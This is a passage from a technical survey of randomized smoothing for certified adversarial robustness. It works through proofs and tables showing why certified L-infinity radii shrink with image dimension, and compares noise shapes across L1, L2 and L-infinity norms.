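They say that noise η certifies an L-infinity radius ε at lead γ if, whenever p_A − p_B exceeds γ, no change v of up to ε per coordinate alters the smoothed label, whatever the base classifier. By their Lemma 1.1, the total variation distance between η and η + v is then at most γ for every such v.

The proof constructs a base classifier that breaks the certificate whenever the distance is larger. If it exceeds γ for some v, there is a region A with

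P[η ∈ A] − P[η + v ∈ A] > γ.

Write q for the second probability. Let f be a random classifier with two labels, 1 and 0. Inside A it returns 1 with probability 1 − q/2, and outside A with probability ½ − q/2. If a noisy copy falls in A with probability P, the share of votes for label 1 is

P(1 − q/2) + (1 − P)(½ − q/2) = ½ + (P − q)/2.

We can take the original input to be the zero vector, since its location doesn't matter. At zero, P is greater than q + γ, so label 1 has more than ½ + γ/2 of the vote, its lead exceeds γ, and the certificate applies. At v, P equals q and the vote is tied. Lowering the probability of label 1 by a tiny amount everywhere makes it lose at v but keeps its lead at zero above γ. The label therefore changes within the certified radius, which contradicts the certificate.

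The lemma's bound on the total variation distance can be loose by up to a factor of two. The crude overlap argument shows that a distance below γ/2 is sufficient to keep the label from changing, while the lemma shows only that a distance of at most γ is necessary. With Gaussian noise and a 75-to-25 vote, the lead γ is 0.5, and the label can change once the distance passes 0.26.

### How far noise must spread along a line

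The next step concerns a single number. If one can add a to a random number η without changing its distribution by more than γ in total variation, then η must be spread out over a range comparable with a. Blum and colleagues make this precise in Lemma 3.1:

E[η²] ≥ a²(1 − γ)/(200γ²).

They prove it with two separate arguments, one for large γ and one for small.

For large γ, let u = 4E[η²]/a². By Chebyshev's inequality, η lies within a/2 of zero with probability at least 1 − u. By the same inequality, η + a lies within a/2 of the point a with probability at least 1 − u, and so within a/2 of zero with probability at most u. The two distributions thus differ by at least 1 − 2u on the interval around zero. Since they may differ by at most γ, 1 − 2u ≤ γ, and hence

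E[η²] ≥ a²(1 − γ)/8.

This is a poor bound when γ is small, because it never exceeds a²/8, although nearly indistinguishable distributions ought to require far more spread. The second argument shows that no interval of length a can hold more than γ of the probability. Blum and colleagues prove this by cutting the whole line into intervals, but a single comparison also does it. The number η + a is at least c + a exactly when η is at least c. So the probabilities that η + a and η reach c + a differ by

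P[η ≥ c] − P[η ≥ c + a] = P[c ≤ η < c + a],

and the left-hand side is at most the total variation distance.

Probability that cannot pile up in short intervals has to spread out. At most 2τ/a + 1 intervals of length a cover everything within τ of zero, so η lies there with probability at most γ(2τ/a + 1). By Markov's inequality,

E|η| ≥ τ(1 − γ − 2γτ/a).

The best choice is τ = a(1 − γ)/(4γ), which gives E|η| ≥ a(1 − γ)²/(8γ). Squaring gives

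E[η²] ≥ a²(1 − γ)⁴/(64γ²).

The first bound is at least as strong as Lemma 3.1 when γ is 0.2 or more, and the second is when γ is about 0.31 or less, so together they cover every value of γ. The constant 200 has no special significance, and Blum and colleagues say they did not try to optimize their constants.

### Corners of the cube at right angles

An image has many coordinates, but the result for a line applies along any direction in image space. For a permitted change v, measure how far the noise extends in the direction of v, by taking Z = vᵀη/‖v‖₂. Adding v to the noise adds exactly ‖v‖₂ to Z. Looking only at Z discards information, so the total variation distance can only fall, and it stays at most γ. Lemma 3.1 with a = ‖v‖₂ then gives

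E[Z²] ≥ ‖v‖₂²(1 − γ)/(200γ²).

The longer v is in L2, the more noise there must be along it. The longest changes in the L-infinity ball reach the corners of the cube, where every coordinate is ε or −ε and the L2 length is ε√d. One such direction would prove little, because noise that only brightened or darkened the whole picture could be large in that direction and zero in every direction at right angles to it. Blum and colleagues therefore need many corner directions at right angles to one another, so that noise along one contributes nothing to the others.

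A doubling rule supplies them. Start with the one-coordinate vector (1). Given a set of perpendicular vectors with entries ±1, replace each v by two vectors of twice the length, (v, v) and (v, −v). For four coordinates this produces

(1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, −1, 1).

The inner product of (v, v) with (w, −w) is vᵀw − vᵀw = 0. The inner products of (v, v) with (w, w) and of (v, −v) with (w, −w) are both 2vᵀw, which is zero when v and w are different vectors from the old set. So the new vectors are also perpendicular to each other.

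The rule works whenever d, the number of coordinates, is a power of two. For any other d, the vectors use only the first b coordinates, where b is the largest power of two below d, and are zero in the rest. Since b is more than d/2, at least half of the possible directions remain. On ImageNet, b is 131,072 and d is 150,528.

Multiplied by ε, each of these b vectors is a permitted attack with an L2 length of ε√b. The noise along each must therefore have a mean square of at least ε²b(1 − γ)/(200γ²). Because the directions are perpendicular, Pythagoras' theorem lets one add the mean squares, and the sum cannot exceed the mean square of the noise vector's full length:

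E‖η‖₂² ≥ b · ε²b(1 − γ)/(200γ²) ≥ ε²d²(1 − γ)/(800γ²).

The last step replaces b² with d²/4, which gives the L-infinity case of Theorem 1.2. For general p ≥ 2, d^(2 − 2/p) replaces d².

One factor of d in the result is expected, since the squared length of a noise vector is a sum of d terms. The other comes from the length of the attacks. Averaged over the coordinates, the mean square of the noise must be at least ε²d(1 − γ)/(800γ²), so the typical noise on a pixel grows at least as fast as √d for a fixed ε. In L2, the same calculation gives a bound on this average that doesn't depend on d.

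### Nearly every pixel, and the heavy-tail claim

The average could be large because a few pixels have enormous noise while many have almost none. To rule this out, Blum and colleagues remove coordinates one at a time, starting with the one whose noise has the largest mean square. An attacker may leave the removed coordinates unchanged, so the noise on the m remaining coordinates satisfies the same condition in m dimensions. By Theorem 1.2, the mean squares of the noise on those m coordinates average at least ε²m(1 − γ)/(800γ²), so the largest is at least that.

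After removing just under 99% of the coordinates, m is still at least d/100. At least 99% of coordinates therefore satisfy

E[η_i²] ≥ ε²d(1 − γ)/(80,000γ²).

This is the main part of Theorem 1.3. The bound still grows with d for nearly every pixel, but its constant is a hundred times worse, so the guaranteed noise level is ten times lower.

The theorem also has a part about i.i.d. noise. If ζ is the noise on one coordinate, then for some s greater than cε(1 − γ)/γ,

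P[|ζ| > s] ≥ (cε(1 − γ)/(γs))²,

where c is a fixed constant. The proof first shows that the length of the noise vector averages at least εd(1 − γ)/(24γ). The largest of the d noise values must then average at least 1/√d times that. If the tail of the distribution lay below the stated curve for every s, the largest of d draws would be too small.

Blum and colleagues conclude that the noise distribution must be heavy-tailed, meaning that large values are more common than any exponential decay would allow. This is correct if one fixed distribution has to work in every dimension, since its variance would have to exceed every bound. It does not hold for each dimension separately, because their appendix shows that Gaussian noise, which is not heavy-tailed, meets the total variation condition if σ is (9/2)(ε/γ)√d. Such a Gaussian satisfies the inequality because the inequality only has to hold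 at one value of s, which can be close to σ.

Neither group's theorem restricts the radius that Cauchy noise might certify, because the theorems only require the noise to have a large enough variance, and Cauchy noise has infinite variance. A different base classifier f does restrict it. Let f count the coordinates in which the noisy copy is brighter than the original input. Brightening every pixel by ε changes the expected count in proportion to dε for small ε, while the count varies by chance by only about √d/2. The certifiable radius for Cauchy noise of a fixed width therefore also falls as 1/√d.

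### What the bounds require on ImageNet

At σ = 0.5 and a 99-to-1 vote, Gaussian smoothing certifies an L-infinity radius of about 0.8/255 on ImageNet. At these settings, Theorem 1 of Kumar and colleagues limits the radius to about 2.3/255 for every i.i.d. noise distribution it covers, so none of them can certify 8/255. The Chernoff argument lowers the limit to about 1.4/255 for generalized Gaussian noise with q of at least 1.

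The table gives the noise level for a radius of 8/255 at several votes. The first column is the σ at which Gaussian noise achieves this radius. The other two are lower limits that follow from the theorems. The limit from Blum and colleagues' theorem applies to the root mean square over all coordinates.

| Vote | Gaussian noise, sufficient | I.i.d. noise, at least (Kumar and colleagues) | Any noise, at least (Blum and colleagues) |
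|---|---|---|---|
| 75 to 25 | 18.0 | 8.6 | 0.61 |
| 90 to 10 | 9.5 | 5.4 | 0.24 |
| 99 to 1 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 0.06 |

The last two columns differ greatly. For i.i.d. noise and a 75-to-25 vote, the required noise level is between 8.6 and 18. For noise of arbitrary shape, the theorem allows any value from 0.61 to 18, a range of about a factor of 30. A noise level of 0.61 is ordinary, since Cohen and colleagues used levels up to 1.00 on ImageNet. For 99% of the pixels considered individually, the guaranteed level is only 0.06.

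Most of the factor of 30 comes from identifiable steps in the proof. Lemma 1.1 requires only a total variation distance of at most 0.5, which Gaussian noise achieves with σ = 9.0, half of what the certificate needs. Applying Chebyshev's inequality along the 131,072 directions lowers the guaranteed noise level from 9.0 to about 2.7. The rest comes from rounding, by replacing b with d/2 and using one formula for all values of γ. With less rounding, the same proof requires a noise level of 2.7 instead of 0.61.

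The bound is weakest for lopsided votes, because the factor 1 − γ brings it close to zero. At a 99-to-1 vote and a noise level of 0.5, it would allow a radius of about 64/255. The bound therefore cannot explain why smoothing certifies so little on ImageNet, where large radii depend on nearly unanimous votes.

Blum and colleagues describe the usual conversion from a Gaussian L2 radius as almost optimal for L-infinity. Their theorems support this for the dependence on the dimension d. Kumar and colleagues' theorem is better evidence for the constants, but it doesn't cover correlated noise. In practice, nobody has found a way past the limit using votes alone. In 2026, Lin and colleagues still called certified L-infinity radii inherently small because of this limit.

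### Whether the noise must swamp the image

Blum and colleagues also conclude from their theorems that the noise will "eventually dominate the useful information in the images", because pixel values have a fixed range while the required noise grows with d. This would leave the smoothed classifier useless. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) similarly interprets the impossibility results as proof that a smoothed classifier cannot have both a large certified radius and high standard accuracy.

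The two theorems establish how much noise a certificate needs, but not how much that noise reduces accuracy, which depends on how the image encodes its content. Two artificial datasets with 150,528 coordinates show how much the encoding matters.

In the first, every image is entirely black or entirely white and is labelled accordingly. The base classifier checks whether the average colour value is above ½. Each image lies at an L2 distance of ½√d, or 194, from the decision boundary, and Gaussian smoothing certifies exactly that distance because the classifier is linear. Dividing by √d gives an L-infinity radius of ½. No classifier could have a larger one here, because a change of ½ turns both kinds of image into the same grey. Noise with σ of about 83 would give a 99-to-1 vote. The smoothed classifier would be right on every image, even though noise that strong would make the individual pixels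 unreadable.

In the second dataset one colour value, 0 or 1, determines the label, and the other 150,527 are irrelevant. The natural classifier uses only that value, so changes below ½ per coordinate don't affect its prediction. Its L2 distance to the boundary is also ½, so Gaussian smoothing certifies an L-infinity radius of only ½/√d at any σ. That is about a third of a level out of 255, and 388 times smaller than the classifier's true radius. Someone who knew which value mattered could put light noise on it and heavy noise on all the others. This is consistent with Theorem 1.3, which doesn't constrain the noise on 1% of the coordinates.

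Photographs lie between these extremes, but higher resolution moves them towards the first. In Cohen and colleagues' Proposition 7, the tolerable σ grows in proportion to the image's side length, and therefore to √d. The 2020 theorems require noise to grow at the same rate.

Research on diffusion models for image generation supports the same point. *On the Importance of Noise Scheduling for Diffusion Models* (2023) observes that the same noise level destroys less information in a larger image, because neighbouring pixels are more alike while the noise on each stays independent. *NoiseShift* (2025) credits that paper with measuring the effect, and reports that a fixed amount of noise degrades 256 × 256 images far more than 1024 × 1024 ones.

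*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) derives a rate of noise growth from an image whose n pixels all have the same value. Averaging the noisy pixels estimates that value with an error proportional to 1/√n, so the noise can grow as √n without making the estimate worse. The paper notes that constant images are unrealistic. To set the adjustment for real images, its developers asked people which generated pictures they preferred. People strongly preferred adjustments above 1.5 but cared less about the exact value beyond that, and the developers chose 3.0 for 1024 × 1024 pixels. This evidence is indirect, since a pleasing picture is a different goal from a correct label, but it suggests that part of the √n growth remains in real photographs.

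The word "eventually" is therefore wrong if d grows because cameras gain resolution. When a 75-to-25 vote certifies an L-infinity radius of 8/255, averaging the noisy picture down to 32 × 32 pixels leaves Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 2.6, whatever the original resolution.

Noise of 2.6 on a 32 × 32 picture is still more than twice the distance from black to white, so a certificate at 8/255 remains very hard to obtain at every resolution. The difficulty comes from the size of ε relative to the coarse features that distinguish the classes. Blum and colleagues' conclusion would hold for data in which each new coordinate adds information found in no other coordinate, because averaging could not recover the information that the noise destroys.

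A 2021 bound by Wu and colleagues is open to a similar misreading. For noise that is symmetric about the origin, it limits even the L2 radius to 5/√d times the radius of a ball that holds a given share of the noise. For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, the radius of that ball is about σ√d, so the limit stays near 5σ in every high dimension. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) restates the bound and says that the limit diminishes as d grows, which is not true in this Gaussian case.

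Blum and colleagues suggest avoiding this result by reducing the dimension of the image before smoothing, for example with principal component analysis or an autoencoder. This can only work if most of the coordinates are redundant, in which case the noise might not have obscured the image even without the reduction.

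## How far the limit extends: other noise shapes and other norms

The third proof of February 2020 came from a group at Microsoft Research. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) derive certificates for many noise distributions and find the noise shape that suits each norm. They then prove a limit on L_p radii that applies even if the noise distribution changes from one input to the next.

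### A radius for any noise distribution

The worst-case regions for Gaussian noise are half-spaces because its density ratio depends on a single inner product. For most other noise, the regions have shapes that are hard to measure. Yang and colleagues give two ways to find a radius in these cases.

The differential method extends the slope argument of Salman and colleagues. Let p be the combined vote share of all labels except the winner, so that the winner keeps its majority while p is below ½. Suppose the attacker moves the input at unit speed, measured in the norm of interest, and let V(p) be the fastest rate at which p can grow under any base classifier. Raising p by a small amount dp takes a distance of at least dp/V(p), which gives a certified radius of

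R = ∫ dp/V(p), taken from 1 − p_A to ½.

To find V, we write the noise density as proportional to exp(−ψ(z)). If u is the attack direction and h(x + z) is the probability that f returns a losing label on the noisy copy x + z, then p grows at the rate E[h(x + z)(u·∇ψ(z))]. As in the Gaussian case, the worst h puts all its weight on the noise vectors with the largest u·∇ψ(z). The rate is linear in u, so we only need to check the corners of the norm's unit ball. In L1, the corners are moves along a single coordinate.

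Take Laplace noise, with density proportional to exp(−‖z‖₁/λ). The derivative of ψ along a coordinate is 1/λ half the time and −1/λ the other half. The worst h uses only the positive half, so V(p) = p/λ and

R = λ ln(1/(2(1 − p_A))).

For noise that is uniform on the cube from −λ to λ, moving the cube a short distance r along one axis exposes a fraction r/(2λ) of its volume, whatever p is. Hence V(p) = 1/(2λ) and

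R = 2λ(p_A − ½).

Other groups had already derived both radii separately in 2019.

The level set method calculates the Neyman–Pearson regions exactly, but only if the surfaces of equal density are highly symmetric, such as concentric balls or cubes. It produces a lookup table of radii instead of a formula. The differential method can give a slightly smaller radius than the exact one, because its integral allows a different worst-case classifier at every step. For one spherically symmetric noise distribution, the difference was very slight in 2 and 4 dimensions and too small to see in 32 and 1,024.

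The table gives the L1 radius for three kinds of noise with the same standard deviation σ per coordinate. The Gaussian radius is the usual L2 radius, which is also valid for L1 because a perturbation's L2 length never exceeds its L1 length.

| p_A | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.35σ | 0.25σ | 0.16σ |
| 0.75 | 0.87σ | 0.67σ | 0.49σ |
| 0.90 | 1.39σ | 1.28σ | 1.14σ |
| 0.99 | 1.70σ | 2.33σ | 2.77σ |
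| 0.999 | 1.73σ | 3.09σ | 4.39σ |

Of the three, uniform noise certifies the largest radius for close votes and the smallest for lopsided ones. Its radius can't exceed √3σ even for a unanimous vote, because two cubes whose centers are that far apart along one axis share only half their volume.

### Wulff crystals

Suppose the noise is uniform on a convex set S of volume 1. Shifting S by a small vector v leaves part of the original set uncovered, and the volume of that part equals the length of v times the area of the projection of S along v. The attacker chooses the permitted v that maximizes this volume, so the best S minimizes that maximum.

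For L1 attacks, only the shadows along the coordinate axes matter. The Loomis–Whitney inequality implies that the product of the areas of these d shadows is at least 1, so at least one shadow has an area of 1 or more. For an axis-aligned cube of volume 1, every such shadow has an area of exactly 1, so no convex set of the same volume has a smaller largest shadow.

The general answer is the Wulff crystal, which George Wulff proposed in 1901 as the shape that gives a crystal the least surface energy for its volume. Let N(x) be the average of |xᵀy| over the corners y of the norm's unit ball, or over its whole surface for L2. The Wulff crystal is the set of points z for which zᵀx ≤ N(x) for every x. It is a cube for L1 attacks and a ball for L2 attacks. For L-infinity attacks it is a rhombus in two dimensions and a rhombic dodecahedron in three, and it has no simple description in higher dimensions.

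Yang and colleagues prove that the Wulff crystal is the best support for uniform noise among all sets of the same volume, convex or not. They extend this to non-uniform noise by comparing densities that are symmetric about zero and whose regions of high density have the same volumes. Among these, V(½) is smallest when the regions have the shape of the Wulff crystal. The extended theorem identifies the best noise for inputs on which the winner barely has a majority. It doesn't cover lopsided votes, for which the table shows that another shape can be better. It also fixes volumes, which control the noise level σ only indirectly.

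In theory, noise close to Gaussian is preferable for L-infinity. The permitted attacks form a cube whose corners are vectors of plus and minus ones, so by Khintchine's inequality N(x) lies between 0.71 and 1 times the L2 length of x. The crystal therefore fits between two balls whose radii differ by a factor of √2. On CIFAR-10, spherically symmetric noise gave higher certified L-infinity accuracy than noise shaped like a cube or an L1 ball.

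Spherical alternatives to Gaussian noise have improved little on it in L2. After tuning, exponential and power-law noise matched the Gaussian's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 but did not surpass it. Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*, derive a certified radius for one such family and find that the radius converges to the ordinary Gaussian formula as the dimension grows.

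### What uniform noise gained in L1

The prediction for L1 agreed well with experiments. Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with each kind of noise, and certified them with 100,000 votes and α = 0.001. For each L1 radius, the table gives the best certified accuracy across all noise levels. The Laplace rows are their replication of the previous best method, by Teng and colleagues.

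| Dataset and noise | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Laplace | 48% | 40% | 26% | 19% | 14% |
| ImageNet, uniform | 55% | 49% | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| ImageNet, uniform with stability training | 60% | 55% | 48% | 43% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 61% | 39% | 16% | 7% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 70% | 59% | 43% | 27% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform with stability training | 70% | 60% | 47% | 39% | 28% |

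Pre-training on ImageNet raised the CIFAR-10 figure at radius 4.0 to 33%. An L1 radius of 4.0 is large enough to include changing one pixel from black to white, which has an L1 length of 3.

A Gaussian L2 certificate also holds in L1 at the same radius, but on ImageNet the certified accuracies of Cohen and colleagues are well below those for uniform noise at every radius. Carlini and colleagues used much larger models and reached 71.1% certified accuracy at L2 radius 0.5, and therefore at least 71.1% at L1 radius 0.5. At small radii, then, a better classifier can matter more than a better noise shape.

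The larger radius explains only part of the gain. Yang and colleagues attribute much more of it to the networks being easier to train under uniform noise. At the same σ, a fully connected network was equally accurate on clean images with all three kinds of noise. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, did better with uniform noise, and the Wide ResNet better still. This advantage vanished when the researchers applied a fixed rotation in pixel space to the noise vectors, but only shrank when they rotated the images instead.

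A likely reason is that uniform noise has sharp edges. To certify an L1 radius of 4.0, the noise on each colour value must range at least from −4 to 4. With noise from −4 to 4, a noisy value above 4 can only come from a colour value above 0, and a fully white value produces one an eighth of the time. A network can learn to detect these values. Rotating the noise mixes thousands of independent draws into each coordinate, which makes the noise nearly Gaussian and removes the edges. These edges also make uniform noise weak against L-infinity attacks.

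### Useful smoothing schemes

A very wide Gaussian makes any smoothed classifier robust, but it also makes the classifier nearly constant. An impossibility theorem about the radius therefore has to require some accuracy as well. Yang and colleagues define a smoothing scheme as any rule that assigns a distribution q_x of noisy copies to each input x. For numbers ε, s and ℓ, a scheme is (ε, s, ℓ)-useful with respect to a norm if it meets two conditions:

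1. *Robustness.* For all x and y with ‖x − y‖ < ε, and any set U with q_x(U) ≥ ½ + s, it is also true that q_y(U) ≥ ½.
2. *Accuracy.* For all x and y with ‖x − y‖ ≥ 1, there is a set U with |q_x(U) − q_y(U)| ≥ ℓ.

The set U is the region where a two-class base classifier returns a given label. The first condition is that a vote share of ½ + s certifies a radius of ε. The second is that some base classifier can still distinguish two inputs through the noise if they are at least 1 apart.

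Their Corollary 7.4 states that there is a universal constant c such that, for every p from 1 to infinity, any (ε, s, ℓ)-useful scheme for the L_p norm in d dimensions with s/ℓ < c must have

ε ≤ O(min(1, d^(1/p − 1/2))).

For L-infinity this is O(1/√d), and for L1 and L2 it is a constant.

### Cotype and random signed sums

The proof uses a property of norms called cotype. Take any list of vectors x₁, …, x_n, give each a random sign, and add them up. A norm has cotype 2 with constant C if, for every such list,

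E‖±x₁ ± … ± x_n‖ ≥ (1/C)·√(‖x₁‖² + … + ‖x_n‖²).

A small C means that random signs cannot make the vectors cancel much. In L2, the average squared length of the signed sum equals the sum of the squared lengths, and C is a constant. In L-infinity, let the vectors be the d unit steps along the coordinate axes. Every coordinate of a signed sum is then ±1, so the sum has norm 1, while the square root on the right is √d, and C must be at least √d. In L_p, the signed sums of the same vectors have norm d^(1/p), so C is at least d^(1/2 − 1/p).

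Differences between probability distributions, measured by total variation distance, have cotype 2 with a constant of at most √2. A useful smoothing scheme translates distances between images into distances between distributions, and the mismatch between the cotype constants for these two distances limits how well it can do so.

A rough version of the argument treats the translation as linear. Changing any one colour value from 0 to 1 is a move of L-infinity norm 1, so by the accuracy condition it must shift the noise distribution by at least ℓ. Make all d such changes at once with random signs. By cotype, the combined shift is on average at least ℓ√d/√2. The combined change is still only a move of norm 1, so a move ε times as large shifts the distribution by at least εℓ√d/√2. Robustness allows a shift of at most 2s, by the lemma that Blum and colleagues used. Hence

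ε ≤ 2√2·(s/ℓ)/√d.

The real translation cannot be linear, because total variation distance never exceeds 1. Yang and colleagues prove a theorem for arbitrary schemes with the same dependence on d, but with (s/ℓ)^(1/4) in place of s/ℓ and an unspecified constant.

### How mild the accuracy condition is

The accuracy condition is stricter in L-infinity than it looks, although Yang and colleagues call it very mild because the set U may be completely arbitrary. Two photographs that differ in one colour value, black in one and fully bright in the other, are at distance 1, so a useful scheme must keep them distinguishable, even though no image classifier needs to tell them apart.

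With Gaussian noise, the accuracy condition limits ℓ to 2Φ(1/(2σ)) − 1. This limit is 0.38 at σ = 1 and 0.08 at σ = 5.2, which would certify a change of 8/255 on ImageNet from a 99-to-1 vote. Smoothing with σ = 83 works perfectly on the artificial dataset of all-black and all-white images, but the definition counts it as useful only for ℓ below about 0.005. The corollary therefore shows that noise that leaves single colour values visible cannot certify a large L-infinity radius. Whether a classifier could work with stronger noise depends on how much the pixels of an image have in common.

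The constant bound for L1 and L2 follows almost directly from the choice of units. If ε were greater than 1, the robustness condition would require some pairs of inputs to be nearly indistinguishable, while the accuracy condition would require the same pairs to be distinguishable. This is consistent with Cohen and colleagues' result that the L2 radius doubles when the side length of the image doubles, because doubling the noise makes differences of length 1 harder to detect.

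The theorem also does not apply to votes with s above cℓ, and Yang and colleagues do not give a value for c. Like the bound of Blum and colleagues, the theorem is weakest for lopsided votes. Its advantage is that it covers correlated noise and noise that changes from input to input.

Gaussian noise reaches the bound, up to a constant, for p ≥ 2 but not for L1, although they say it does so in every norm from L1 to L-infinity. Changing every colour value by 1/d has L1 norm 1 but L2 norm only 1/√d, so in high dimension the change is almost undetectable under Gaussian noise with a fixed σ. To satisfy the accuracy condition, σ would have to shrink as 1/√d, and the radius would shrink with it. Uniform noise on a cube of fixed size does reach the bound. After a shift of L1 norm 1, the old and new cubes share at most e^(−1/(2λ)) of their volume in any dimension, and the certified radius 2λ(p_A −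 ½) also doesn't depend on d.

### Symmetric noise in L2

Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Completing the Picture*, turned to L2, where Gaussian smoothing works well. Their first bound covers all continuous noise that is symmetric about the origin, meaning that z and −z are equally likely. Let Ψ(R) be the probability that the noise vector is shorter than R. Then the certified L2 radius r satisfies

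r < (5/√d)·Ψ⁻¹(p_A/(1 − 5 × 10⁻⁷)).

A simple base classifier shows where this comes from. Suppose a ball of radius R around the input holds very slightly more than p_A of the noise. In high dimension, a vector of length R is nearly perpendicular to most directions, so its component along a random direction u exceeds 5R/√d with a probability of only about 3 in 10 million. So for some direction u, cutting off the part of the ball beyond 5R/√d removes almost none of the noise. Let f return the winning label on what remains, which still holds p_A of the noise. If the input moves by 5R/√d along u, a noisy copy lands in this region only if the noise has a component along u of zero or less, which by symmetry has probability at most one half. The winning label therefore no longer has a majority, so no certificate can reach 5R/√d.

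For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, Ψ⁻¹(p_A) is approximately σ(√d + Φ⁻¹(p_A)/√2), so its growth with d cancels the bound's factor of 1/√d. At p_A = 0.999, the bound is about 5.20σ on CIFAR-10 and 5.03σ on ImageNet, while the actual radius is 3.09σ.

The abstract accurately describes the dependence on d as a "constant multiplier" of order 1/√d. The poster states, less accurately, that the radius itself scales as 1/√d. It plots the Gaussian case with σ = 1/√d, which keeps the typical length of the noise vector at 1. The radius then falls as 1/√d because σ does. On ImageNet, this σ is about two thirds of one pixel level on the 0–255 scale, far less than anyone uses for smoothing.

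*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* seems to misread the bound, and it uses the same σ in its own plot. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) says only that the L2 radius does not increase with d, which is correct for fixed σ and fixed votes.

When the noise has a finite variance, a simpler argument gives a similar limit. Choose a coordinate whose noise has a standard deviation of at most σ, and let f depend on that coordinate alone. The Chebyshev step that Kumar and colleagues used for the sum of all coordinates then gives

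r ≤ σ/√(2(1 − p_A)).

This bound holds in every L_p norm, because a change to one coordinate has the same size in all of them. For Gaussian noise, it is stronger than the bound from Wu and colleagues when p_A is below about 0.98 and weaker above that. The bound from Wu and colleagues also covers noise with infinite variance. Under either bound, no symmetric noise can make the L2 radius grow with d while σ and the votes stay fixed.

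Wu and colleagues give a second bound that uses the trained classifier's behaviour at the particular input. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, they report a small gap between the certified radius and their upper bounds. They also extend the results to L_p norms with p above 2 for spherically symmetric noise, where the factor 5/√d becomes 5/d^(1 − 1/p). For Gaussian noise, this again gives a radius of order σd^(1/p − 1/2).

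### Noise levels that vary with the input

The usefulness theorem allows the noise to depend on the input, so choosing σ separately for each image cannot remove the L-infinity limit. Doing so also has a drawback in L2, which Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021) analyze in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*.

Let σ₀ be the noise level at the original image and σ₁ the level at the altered one. If σ₀ and σ₁ differ, the quadratic terms in the density ratio no longer cancel, so the worst-case regions are no longer half-spaces. The region in which a rival label gains most is a ball when σ₁ is smaller than σ₀, and everything outside a ball when σ₁ is larger.

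The danger is that the length of the noise vector reveals σ. That length is close to σ√d, with a relative standard deviation of about 1/√(2d), which is 1.3% on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on ImageNet. Suppose f returns the winning label only if the noise is longer than 0.96σ₀√d. On CIFAR-10, about 99.9% of noise vectors at level σ₀ are long enough. If σ₁ is 5% lower, most are too short and the label changes, even if the image has hardly changed.

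Súkeník and colleagues prove that no certificate is possible between two inputs, however close, if

σ₁/σ₀ < √(1 − 2√(ln(1/(1 − p_A))/d)).

A slightly sharper version of this result gives the following minimum values of σ₁/σ₀. Their ImageNet figures assume images of 256 × 256 pixels.

| p_A | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.946 | 0.973 | 0.997 |
| 0.99 | 0.924 | 0.961 | 0.995 |
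| 0.999 | 0.908 | 0.953 | 0.994 |

These ratios are necessary but not sufficient, because at a positive distance the attacker also benefits from the shift, so σ₁ must be even closer to σ₀. With a constant σ of 0.5 and p_A = 0.999, a CIFAR-10 image has a certified radius of 1.54. Certifying even a radius of 1 with a varying σ requires σ to be at least about 0.48 for every image within that distance.

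Three earlier methods had optimized σ for each test image and then applied the formula for constant σ. Súkeník and colleagues show that these certificates are invalid, and they obtain valid ones by limiting how fast σ can change:

|ln σ(x) − ln σ(y)| ≤ r‖x − y‖₂.

At distance a from x, the noise level then lies between σ₀e^(−ra) and σ₀e^(ra). They prove that only these two extremes need checking, which makes the certificate computable. Their σ(x) increases with the average distance from x to its 20 nearest training images, because they expect isolated images to lie further from a decision boundary. They set r to 0.01 or 0.02, so σ changes by at most 1% or 2% per unit of L2 distance.

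The method had so little freedom that its gains were small. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, it certified more images than a constant σ at base levels of 0.12 and 0.25, but generally did worse at 0.50. The sudden drop in certified accuracy at large radii became less severe because some images received a larger σ. Neither standard accuracy nor the differences in accuracy between classes changed significantly. Numerical problems kept the method from running on ImageNet.

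Higher resolution makes the restriction tighter. If σ and the certified radius both grow as √d, and σ may change by only a fraction of order 1/√d within that radius, then r, the allowed relative change in σ per unit distance, must shrink as 1/d. Typical distances between images grow only as √d, so the relative difference in σ between two typical images must shrink as 1/√d. This restriction applies when σ changes gradually, and the method of Sun, Mao and Vechev avoids it by holding σ constant around each certified input.

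### Noise and radius by norm

The table assumes a two-way vote and noise with standard deviation σ on every coordinate. The upper bounds for L1 and L2 come from the single-coordinate argument and hold for any continuous noise that is symmetric about the origin. Kumar and colleagues derived the other upper bounds for i.i.d. noise. For L1, uniform noise had the highest certified accuracy in Yang and colleagues' tests, although Laplace noise gives a larger radius when the vote is lopsided.

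| Norm | Best known noise | Certified radius | Upper bound | Dependence on d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Uniform on a cube | 2√3σ(p_A − ½) | σ/√(2(1 − p_A)) | none |
| L2 | Gaussian | σΦ⁻¹(p_A) | σ/√(2(1 − p_A)) | none |
| L_p, 2 < p < ∞ | Gaussian | σΦ⁻¹(p_A) · d^(1/p − 1/2) | σ/√(2(1 − p_A)) · d^(1/p − 1/2) | d^(1/p − 1/2) |
| L-infinity | Gaussian | σΦ⁻¹(p_A)/√d | σ/√(2d(1 − p_A)) | 1/√d |

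## Certificates that use more than class probabilities, 2020 to 2026

The limits on smoothing apply because a black-box certificate must hold for every base classifier with the same vote, even one that only adds up the colour values. A certificate that can rule out such classifiers is not bound by these limits. Some groups tried to rule them out by measuring more of f's behaviour around x, and others by restricting how f may use the image.

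### The slope of the vote

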